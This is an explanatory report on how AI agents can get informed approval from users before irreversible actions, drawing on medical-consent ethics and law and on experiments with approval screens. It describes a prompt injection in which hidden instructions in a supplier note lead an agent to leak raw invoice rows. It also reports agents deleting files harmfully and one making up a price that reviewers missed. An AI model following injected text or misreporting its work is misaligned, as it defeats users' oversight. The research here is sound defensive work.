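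These figures are invented, and the 0.5% would be the hardest to estimate in practice. If the alternative to the check is an ordinary prompt, the 60% should include only problems that the prompt would have missed. The loss should include losses to other people, such as the bookkeeper's four colleagues. Averages also understate the value of a check against a loss that the person couldn't bear, which is why people buy insurance.

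The calculation still leaves out how each check affects the others. Suppose a check on a $20 purchase makes the person less attentive, so the next check on a $5,000 payment is one percentage point less likely to reveal a problem. That costs 0.005 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $0.25, about four times what the small check was worth.

Turan simulated the same trade-off with 125 deliberately difficult actions. The penalty for allowing an action that should be blocked was 50 times the penalty for a needless prompt. If the reviewer never tired, asking about almost every action gave the lowest total penalty. Turan then assumed that the reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews and became less reliable with each one after that.

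With a limit of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the person reviewed everything, but 42% did when they reviewed 64% of the actions. Across the limits Turan tried, the best share to review was between 64% and 72%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, so they aren't evidence about real people. The best share would presumably be much lower in ordinary work, because two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking.

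Small losses can also add up. An agent that makes 250 mistaken purchases of $20 has spent $5,000, although no single purchase justified a check. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". The more irreversible an action is, the more of the budget it uses, and once the budget is gone the agent must stop until a person authorises it again. The same method would work for purchases, with a check after every $500 spent, for example.

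### Rules set in advance

An agent can also ask less often if people set rules before it starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's request, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

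One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on the ten that a model had picked. The third group started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The 35 people in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they stopped 40% of all unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group that had the model's help. After Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between the third group and the model-assisted group could be due to chance.

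Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they themselves had said beforehand the agent should never take, and that later came up under an "ask" rule. They may have been more relaxed than usual because nothing real was at stake.

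The group with the model's help had a similar problem. The model picked out all seven unrequested actions, but people approved them in 142 of 308 cases. So when an automated reviewer passes difficult cases to a person through an ordinary prompt, the person can end up approving many of the actions it caught. Comprehension checks seem better used on these cases than on a random sample of prompts.

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking anything the user needed, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't foresee what would come up. Overall, though, "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. Yan suggests that the system propose narrower rules as it goes along, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has repeatedly approved. For reversible actions, the agent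 could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably shorten the total time, which included setting the rules. The prompts under "ask" rules took about nine seconds each, or $0.15 at $60 an hour. A 40-second check takes more than four times as long, so only a few actions, even under an "ask" rule, would merit one.

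### When in a task to ask

A mistake in the third step of a long task can spoil every step after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should stop and ask the user so that the whole task takes as little time as possible. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. Asking after every step would catch errors early but waste time when there are none.

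The method uses the chance that the agent gets each step right, the time a person takes to confirm the result and find an error, and the time the agent takes to redo the work. For each possible gap between confirmations, it adds the confirmation time to the expected time for finding and redoing mistakes. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the quickest schedule.

In a test with simulated agents, 48 people supervised online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated schedule, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people confirmed only at the end. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the schedule. The simulated agents got only 87.5% to 93% of steps right,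 and a more reliable agent would need fewer interruptions.

Zhou and colleagues count only time, and they assume that the agent can redo any step it got wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a shopping cart but not for a payment or a deleted database. Saving 36 seconds does not justify delaying a check until after a payment has gone through. The researchers leave compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

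Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, suggest asking the user when the agent departs from its expected path instead of at every step. They expect constant requests for consent to fail as cookie banners did, but say that where to set the threshold is still an open question. If an action is irreversible, the check has to come before the agent takes it. An agent planning a trip can compare hotels, fill in the forms and hold refundable seats without interrupting the user, then check once that the user understands the whole itinerary, just before it pays for anything non-refundable.

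## Deciding what the person has to understand

A comprehension check before an irreversible action needs a short list of key facts, because an agent could tell the user any number of true things about the action. Deleting the bookkeeper's folder, for example, would destroy last year's tax records, but it would also break links in old emails and add a line to a log. Beauchamp and Faden (1995) observe in *Informed Consent* that consent would be impossible to obtain if it required complete understanding and meaningless if it required only a signed form. The best guidance on choosing the key facts comes from decades of argument about consent in medicine.

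### How much understanding consent requires

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. One is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and largely free from other people's control. The other is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In the book's example, a 19-year-old decides after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. Her decision is an autonomous authorisation, but the hospital has no valid consent under the rules. A click on "Approve" can be the opposite, since it satisfies the software's rules even if the user has no idea what they are permitting.

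Substantial understanding is much less than complete understanding. Beauchamp and Faden require people to understand only the material risks and benefits, meaning those a reasonable patient would need to know to choose among the alternatives. This knowledge can come from any source, so a doctor having a familiar operation could give informed consent without any explanation.

Even this standard may be too demanding. Many people in medical studies misunderstand basic facts about the research, so on Faden and Beauchamp's view a lot of it seems to go ahead without informed consent. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that such a view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, makes researchers wholly responsible for what participants understand, and would require them to stop many otherwise ethical studies. Beauchamp and Faden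 partly answer this by allowing institutions to weigh autonomous choice against efficiency and against what they can fairly ask of their staff. A hospital could then accept a patient's yes to a minor procedure while acknowledging that the patient was poorly informed.

Sreenivasan's own argument starts from the purpose of understanding, which is to let people protect their interests. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, explains that the argument covers only trials that an ethics committee has approved, that are past the first phase of testing, and whose benefits to the participant outweigh the risks without counting benefits to anyone else. Because such a trial serves the participant's clinical interests anyway, Sreenivasan says, their consent is valid if they agree voluntarily after hearing the relevant information, even if they have misunderstood the risks.

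Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify, because research usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the participant. Sreenivasan has since found an argument that doesn't depend on the balance of risks and benefits. As Crisp reports in *Waiver or Understanding?*, many jurisdictions let people who join a randomised trial decline to hear the details. Participants may have good reasons to decline, such as avoiding information overload or not wanting to lose their nerve about a potentially helpful treatment. If respect for autonomy allows people to decline the information, it can't also require them to understand it. Crisp finds this argument powerful but notes that an opponent could reject Sreenivasan's idea of autonomy.

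For AI agents, the automated reviewer has roughly the role of the ethics committee. If it can determine that an action serves the user's interests, Sreenivasan's original argument is a good reason not to test the user. But comprehension checks are mostly for actions where the right choice depends on the user's own wishes, and the argument gives little reason to skip them in those cases.

Everyone accepts a no from someone who doesn't understand what they are refusing, and Sreenivasan also asks why a yes given without understanding should count for less. Bromwich answers that a yes permits something that would otherwise violate the person's rights, while a no leaves those rights unchanged. An agent can apply this distinction by testing understanding before it acts on a yes and accepting a no without a test. A mistaken refusal can do harm if a deadline passes, but usually the agent can ask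 again.

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) argue that people don't have to understand everything that others have to tell them. Suppose a drug has risks A, B and C. One researcher knows only about A and B, tells a participant about both, and adds that there may be unknown risks. Another researcher knows about all three but tells a second participant exactly what the first was told. Both participants understand the same things, but only the first seems to have given valid consent. Millum and Bromwich conclude that withholding a risk is wrong because it is a way of controlling someone's decision, not because it leaves a gap in their understanding.

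On their account, the person asking for consent must disclose anything they know if they have reason to think it is relevant and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The person consenting needs to understand much less: that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are permitting. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has permitted a small sample from the arm, but not the removal of two pints, because both of them take the words to mean a small sample.

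A bookkeeper who thinks the deletion removes only their own copy would fail this test, because they are wrong about what they are permitting. But a bookkeeper who knows that the whole folder will be deleted, and is wrong only about the backup, would pass, which seems too lenient. Millum and Bromwich consider a similar problem, in which a patient called Billy stares out of the window while the doctor explains the risks of a brain implant trial, then agrees to take part. They reply that researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, that this duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise, and that researchers should therefore sometimes test understanding.

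Dougherty (2020) argues in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that ignorance of a major risk can invalidate consent. In one example, a medic finds a refugee under the rubble of a shelter, and the two share no language. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee before the engineers arrive. The medic mimes moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows what they are permitting. But the refugee knows neither the risk nor the alternatives, so Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up can't justify the move and the medic has to work out what is best for the refugee.

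Millum and Bromwich could reply, as they do about Billy, that the medic has valid permission but also a duty of care. Who is right makes little difference to someone building an agent, because on either view a user about to lose something important should know what the action does, what major losses it may cause and what they could do instead.

### What the law requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what doctors must tell patients. Under the professional standard, doctors mention what other doctors usually mention. The reasonable-person standard covers what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard covers what the particular patient would find pertinent, given their own values. Suppose an agent is about to delete a bookkeeper's folder. Under the professional standard, it would probably give the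 folder's name and file count, since software usually displays those. A reasonable person would also want to know that there is no backup. Under the individual standard, the agent would also mention that the folder contains tax records if the bookkeeper needs them for an audit in March.

Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from the professional standard. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who hadn't told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities. The doctor had left out the risk because it could have changed the patient's decision, which is why the patient needed to know about it.

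The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The judges added that doctors can't meet this duty by bombarding patients with technical information or by routinely collecting signatures. Dunn, in *Between the Reasonable and the Particular*, argues that doctors must weigh autonomy and wellbeing in each case to decide what to disclose.

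Rules for medical research address understanding more directly. According to the Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of principles for US research, "Investigators are responsible for ascertaining that the subject has comprehended the information" (quoted by Millum and Bromwich). Under a 2018 revision of the US rules, consent must begin with a concise presentation of the key information most likely to help people understand why they might or might not want to take part. Millum and Bromwich think this presentation should contain what people must understand to give valid consent, plus whatever real participants would consider relevant and expect to hear.

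US medical law still concentrates on what doctors tell patients. The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of the law, and the main section on informed consent in its first summary of medical malpractice sets standards for adequate disclosure (Hall, 2024, *Informed Consent in the Restatement*). Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that doctors should also have a legal duty to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

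Online contracts require much less. US courts generally enforce a website's terms if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something that clearly showed assent. Whether the user understood the terms hardly matters. Dougherty thinks this is fair when the terms are of reasonable length, because people who tick the box without reading have taken responsibility for their own ignorance.

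The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with automated systems. For example, someone who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a shop's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. A screen that shows the order and asks the buyer to confirm it would normally count as such a chance, even if the buyer barely looked. The provision covers errors people make in dealing with someone else's system, so it may not help a person whose own AI agent ordered the wrong thing.

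A developer could therefore satisfy contract law with a prompt that teaches users nothing. The duties of doctors and researchers are a better model for irreversible actions, because an agent can often find out facts about the consequences that the user doesn't know. Millum and Bromwich also warn against copying the look of a contract. Research consent forms often resemble terms and conditions, which gives participants the false impression that nobody expects them to understand what they sign.

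### Choosing the key facts

An agent can turn these standards into a list as follows:

1. List the action's effects, using information from the systems it will change.
2. Keep the effects that could change this person's decision.
3. Add, if they are missing, who else the action would hurt, when undoing it becomes impossible and what the reversible alternative is.
4. Cut the list to about three, keeping the facts that matter most and that this person is most likely to be wrong about.

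The agent may not be able to find out everything it needs. Millum and Bromwich say researchers can't disclose risks they don't know about, but have a professional duty to keep up with their field. An agent should likewise look for a backup before it asks about a deletion. If it can't tell whether one exists, that uncertainty is a key fact too. Dougherty argues that people can take responsibility for a risk they don't fully grasp if they know it exists and roughly how bad it could be. The bookkeeper could make a reasonable decision after reading "I could not find a backup, and without one these files are gone for good".

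To judge what could change someone's decision, the agent needs some idea of what they care about. Chwang's *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* defends a pragmatic test, under which people should be told what they need to know to decide. Millum and Bromwich suggest starting with what one could reasonably expect to be relevant, then asking whether the person wants to know more. A developer could write a default list of facts for each kind of action, such as the amount, recipient and refund terms for a payment. The agent could then add facts that the user's messages make important. It should be more reluctant to drop a default fact than to add a new one, because its guess that the user doesn't care may be wrong.

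The items in step 3 need their own line because users may never think to ask about them. A person who wants more storage may not wonder who else uses the folder or whether archiving it would work just as well.

Three is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result, but there are good reasons to keep the list short. Isles (2013), in *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent*, cites evidence that people understand less as consent forms get longer and are unlikely to read forms of more than four pages. Even so, the median length of forms in Australian clinical trials rose from 7 pages in 2000 to 11 in 2005, largely because of legal requirements. Isles favours a short summary followed by the details.

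Experts also tend to list more facts than they would require people to understand. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, had a panel agree on what people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. The panel then learned that many people wouldn't understand all of it. According to Millum and Bromwich, for several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who didn't understand that fact. Developers can ask of each fact whether they would want the agent to stop if a user got it wrong. If not, the agent can display the fact without testing the user on it.

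Cutting the list is risky because a fourth or fifth fact may also be serious. The limit should apply only to the facts the agent tests the user on, so that it can still show the others. If an action has six effects that could each change the user's mind, it is probably too big for one approval, and the agent should split it up. For other actions, the user needs to understand only one key fact, which at Citibank was the amount of money about to leave the bank.

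For the bookkeeper's folder, the list might come out like this:

| Effect of the deletion | Could it change the decision? | Is the bookkeeper likely to be wrong about it? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's tax records are among the files | Yes | Possibly | Tests it |
| Four colleagues lose the files too | Yes | Yes, if they think it is their own copy | Tests it |
| Nobody can restore the files afterwards | Yes | Yes, if they expect IT to have a backup | Tests it |
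| The folder holds 3,100 files | Only if they think it is nearly empty | Possibly | Shows it |
| Links in old emails stop working | Hardly | Probably | Leaves it in the details |

The broken links don't need to be on the list of things the bookkeeper has to understand. The links will stay broken permanently, and the bookkeeper probably hasn't thought of them, but few people would keep a folder just so that old links still work. For a lawyer who had cited those links in a court filing, they could be the most important item on the list.

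The agent can show the reversible alternative as a button marked "Archive instead". Only if the bookkeeper still wants to delete the folder does the agent need to test whether they understand the three facts.

### Experts and repeat users

Experts need less explanation, but their knowledge is mostly general. A database administrator knows what deleting a volume does, but may not know that last night's backup failed. All three Citibank reviewers handled the payment as part of their jobs, and all were wrong about what the form would do. For an expert, the agent can leave out how deletion works but keep the facts about this particular database, because a job title is weak evidence that someone knows them.

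Someone who pays the same supplier every month already knows most of what the payment involves, so the agent can check only that they understand what has changed since last time, such as a new account number. If nothing has changed and the amount is within its usual range, an ordinary approval is probably enough.

Repeat users may also want to approve a whole class of actions in advance. Faden and Beauchamp allow for broad authorisations as well as narrow ones, but even a broad one has limits. In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something unannounced as a surprise. If Cameron says yes and Taylor throws a punch, Cameron can fairly complain that this wasn't the kind of surprise they had in mind. Similarly, a user who presses "Always allow" for deleting temporary files hasn't agreed to lose a database that happens to be in the temporary folder. A user granting a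 standing permission therefore mainly needs to understand its limits, such as the largest payment it allows, the most sensitive folder it covers and when it expires.

Some users will prefer not to know the details. Dougherty holds that people can ignore a proper explanation of some facts and still give valid consent. But they must understand that a major risk exists, roughly how large it is, and what the alternatives are. A bookkeeper could reasonably skip the list of 3,100 file names but would need to understand that nobody can restore the files.

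### People who were never asked

According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person who authorises something uses "whatever right, power, or control he or she possesses" to let someone else act. The bookkeeper can't give the agent a right the bookkeeper doesn't have. The four colleagues who will lose their files haven't agreed to it, even if the bookkeeper understands perfectly that this will happen.

The agent has to find out separately whether the bookkeeper is entitled to decide for the others. If the company has put the bookkeeper in charge of the folder, that may be enough, though the colleagues should still get a warning and time to copy what they need. Otherwise the agent should ask the colleagues or their manager, or free up space without touching their files.

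Someone's ability to delete a folder is poor evidence that they are entitled to delete it. Many companies give everyone on a team full access to shared files for convenience, and the agent usually inherits that access from the person it works for. It is even harder to judge whether the person is entitled to act when the agent can't easily reach the people at risk, such as clients whose tax details are in an attachment that a bookkeeper wants to send. The agent should then tell the bookkeeper whose details are in the attachment, and the company needs a rule, enforced by its software, about who may send such details outside the company.

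## Showing the consequences before asking

Most approval prompts show what the agent is about to run, such as a command or tool name, so the person has to work out what will happen. Even after a developer has decided which facts a person must understand, the agent still has to find those facts for each action and display them in a usable form, and either step can go wrong.

### Why a command hides its effects

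*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 158 of them an agent had done confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. Approval prompts that didn't show the user what would happen were a contributing factor in 31 of the 290 reports. In 80, a contributing factor was that the user had let the agent act without asking, and a few reports involved both. People mostly report disasters, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often prompts mislead users, but the reports are useful for seeing how it happens.

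The text of a command may not show what it will do, because the command can run code stored somewhere else. `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but it runs whatever setup.py contains. Building a program can also run scripts that came with other people's packages. A malicious script could read the user's private key for logging in to servers, even though the user saw only an ordinary build command.

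Other commands are too dense to read. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script's only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" on one line, and the prompt could have shown that.

Small details that few people would spot in a prompt can also change what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because a command line treats an unquoted tilde as the home folder.

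Cryptocurrency wallets have the same problem, since they ask people to sign technical requests that can move money irreversibly. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users, of whom 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few said they check when a permission expires. When 30 people judged simulated requests, 40% signed one that gave unlimited access to a token balance and 43% signed one with an ordinary limit, even though they rated the unlimited request as riskier.

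Qin and Duan then gave 64 people a standard wallet screen and another 64 a screen that stated in plain words who could spend how much. The second group was better at identifying risky requests and found the task less demanding. But the plain-language screen also marked requests green, yellow or red, so some of them may have relied on the colour without understanding the request, as many people seem to have done with Chrome's redesigned warning.

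Some agents can already explain a command before running it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E on some permission prompts shows an explanation of the command and its risk. This should help with hard-to-read commands, but it is less reliable when the important code is in another file or a compiled program, because the explanation is then partly a guess.

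### Running the action in a copy

The software can also run the command somewhere harmless and look at what changed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this for each command a coding agent proposes:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which is isolated from the rest of the computer.
2. It runs the command there without network access, recording which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
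3. It condenses the recording into a short report for an automated reviewer.
4. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The typical report is under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 kilobytes for the raw recording. The trial run adds about half a second to a command the reviewer allows.

To test whether observed effects help, the team made 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin. For example, a user might ask the agent to deploy a project by running a certain tool. In the dangerous version, the tool also destroys a source file. The request and the command are identical in both versions, so a reviewer who reads only those can't tell them apart.

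| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Claude Code's auto mode, which the researchers ran with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, reduced this only to 62.7%, because it judged commands by their text, which looked routine.

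Predictions prevented slightly more harm than observations, but they also led the reviewer to block most of the harmless twins. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the reviewer blocked every twin that used one. A confirmation prompt based on such predictions would often warn users about harmless actions, and people learn to click through false warnings.

The details in the report matter too. When the researchers removed the lines showing how a file's contents had changed, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came from tasks where the tool overwrote a file instead of deleting it, since "1 file modified" doesn't show whether the change corrected a typo or ruined a ledger.

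This experiment had no human participants, and seeing the effects may help only a reader who can judge them. When the reviewer was a weaker model, showing it the observed effects cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but didn't reduce harm, which was 25.5% without the effects and 33.3% with them.

A trial run can also cover a whole task. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent works in a copy of the project without prompting the user, then asks for approval once, before merging its changes into the original. Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, holds back all changes to the user's files until the user has reviewed them. It gives the agent a list of changes after each command, so the agent can undo its own mistakes.

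In a test of 11 commands with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. The user could still reject the change, but would have to notice the deletion themselves, because the agent had seen it and thought it was fine.

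Some effects of a trial run reach beyond the copy. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, notes that checking later can reveal more of what happened but may be too late to prevent it. Caper therefore blocks network access during the trial, and YoloFS asks before a command reads a file that the user hasn't cleared. A program may also behave differently the second time it runs, or detect that it is in a trial and wait until the trial ends.

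For a payment, the best substitute is a preview from the system that will carry it out, showing the total, the recipient and the refund terms. An accurate preview at Citibank would have shown about $894 million leaving the bank.

For a message, the preview is the message itself. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use an agent for five everyday tasks, including emailing a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. Students' trust in the agent was lowest on this task (3.1 out of 5), and their desire for it to ask before acting was highest (4.7). Some regretted delegating the email even though they rated the result as successful.

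The bookkeeper's agent would need more than a trial run. Deleting a copy of the shared folder would show which 3,100 files disappear, but the agent would have to get the four colleagues' names from the sharing settings and check the backup system to confirm that there is no backup.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

An action's effect can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives the user no reason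 to refuse.

The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

- Quote the person's own restriction. The screen starts with "summary totals only", exactly as the user wrote it, so nobody has to remember it.
- Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a monitor that records what the agent does, and the software checks again if any of them change after the review.
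- State the combined effect. Just above the buttons, the screen says that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It leaves the user to judge whether that breaks the restriction.
- Link each claim to evidence. The user can open the log entries behind the statement, and if part of the record is missing, the screen says so.

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty volunteers used each of the four interfaces, and each volunteer decided on 12 proposals. Half of the proposals broke the user's restriction.

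| Interface | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

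Compared with the short description, the ledger more than halved the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of proposals that people approve but should refuse. Comprehension rose by almost 25 percentage points. Legitimate approvals fell by about six points, but unsafe approvals fell far more, so people seem to have become both more cautious and better at telling the two apart. The median decision took twice as long, but at $60 an hour, 17 seconds costs only about $0.28, a small price when the action can't be undone.

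However, the ledger both gives people more facts than the short description and organises them. A developer could supply the same facts by attaching the log. The comparison with the log, which contained exactly the same information, is therefore the real test of the ledger's design.

People approved 29 of 120 unsafe proposals with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The ledger's gain in comprehension over the log is just as uncertain. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that only just excludes zero.

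The log had already reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 points, out of a total fall of about 31. A developer with little time should therefore put the facts on the screen first and work on how to arrange them afterward.

Neither design did well when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each design. For example, an agent might copy invoice rows into a spreadsheet, turn the spreadsheet into a chart and attach the chart to a report. A single sentence about the report may not make clear how the rows got there. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a short step-by-step derivation in these cases.

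The volunteers also had an easier job than most users. Half of the proposals they saw were bad, which gave them good reason to stay alert, and the statements on their screens were correct. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms in 5 of 120 harmless cases. When it misses a violation, the user may see a calm but incomplete statement of the consequences. The researchers say that a future study should test whether people notice wrong summaries.

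### Clearer records and false confidence

Related experiments on records of an agent's actions give some reason to worry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used a web-browsing agent and had to notice when its answers were wrong.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a youth ticket price and made one up. The estimate was in the record among many other steps, and only three people noticed it.

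The second study compared shorter versions of the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people caught 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between versions, but people's explanations are consistent with the result. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can still make a mistake while carrying out a reasonable plan.

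For the third study, the researchers added a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. But when people wrongly accepted an error, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

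With only 12 people, these estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the rise. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent mistakenly reported as met were checked too.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with 14 people. They had calculated that only about a quarter of a web agent's steps were needed to verify its answer, so they showed people only the web pages the answer relied on. Average checking time for correctly judged tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but this could be due to chance.

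Other designs have done better. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a visual display of a coding agent's steps helped people answer questions about what the agent had done and where it had gone wrong more than the agent's ordinary log did, though the test used only ten recorded sessions. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that people who saw a diagram of the agent's workflow recalled 94% of its major steps, significantly more than people who read the chat. The diagram helped most clearly with errors visible in its structure and was less suited to errors such as an agent treating a fictional place as if it were in Europe.

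All four papers deal with judging an agent's work afterwards, not approving a deletion beforehand. Still, a person can follow every step an agent took and be wrong about what its next step will do, so it seems better for an approval screen to show the outcome first and keep the steps one click away. A check mark beside "backup exists" should mean that the backup system confirmed it. If the agent only assumed it, the screen should label it "not verified".

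### A poor screen and a good one

Suppose the bookkeeper had asked the agent to free up storage but keep anything needed for the audit. A typical prompt might look like this:

> The agent wants to run a command:
>
> `rm -rf "/srv/shared/Accounts"`
>
> Approve / Cancel

This is accurate, and it names the right folder. But a bookkeeper who thinks that the command removes only their own copy, or that IT has a backup, will find nothing here to contradict them. A better screen would be:

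> You wrote: "Free up some storage, but keep anything we need for the audit."
>
> The agent wants to delete the shared folder "Accounts" from the office server (3,100 files).
>
> You and four colleagues will lose every file in it, including last year's tax records. Nobody will be able to restore them.
>
> See the tax records / See who uses the folder / See the backup check
>
> Archive instead / Delete for everyone / Cancel

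The second screen still takes less than half a minute to read. A trial deletion produces the list of files, the sharing settings identify the colleagues, and the backup system shows that the backup is missing, so none of this information depends on the agent's memory.

The screen quotes the bookkeeper's instruction next to the consequence so that the bookkeeper can judge whether the deletion breaks it. The agent can't be sure, because the auditor may already have the tax records. The wording "Delete for everyone" also repeats the fact the bookkeeper is most likely to be mistaken about when making the decision.

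If a colleague adds files to the folder while the bookkeeper is reading, the software has to update the screen and ask again.

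## What informed-consent research teaches about testing with questions

A clear approval screen helps only if the user understands it, and the agent can check this by asking a question. Medical researchers have tested understanding this way since at least 1969, mostly with people who had agreed to join a clinical trial. They have learned a lot about how often people misunderstand what they sign and which questions reveal the misunderstanding.

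### How much people understand after signing

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined the results of 103 studies and found higher rates of understanding than an earlier review, which Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) summarise in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*. Tam and colleagues think the results differ mainly because they chose their studies differently, for example by leaving out patients with cognitive problems.

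| What people had to understand | Studies up to 2006 | Studies up to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 44% | 75.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 54% | 69.6% |
| The risks | 50% | 67.0% |
| Chance decides which treatment they get (randomisation) | 50% | 52.1% |

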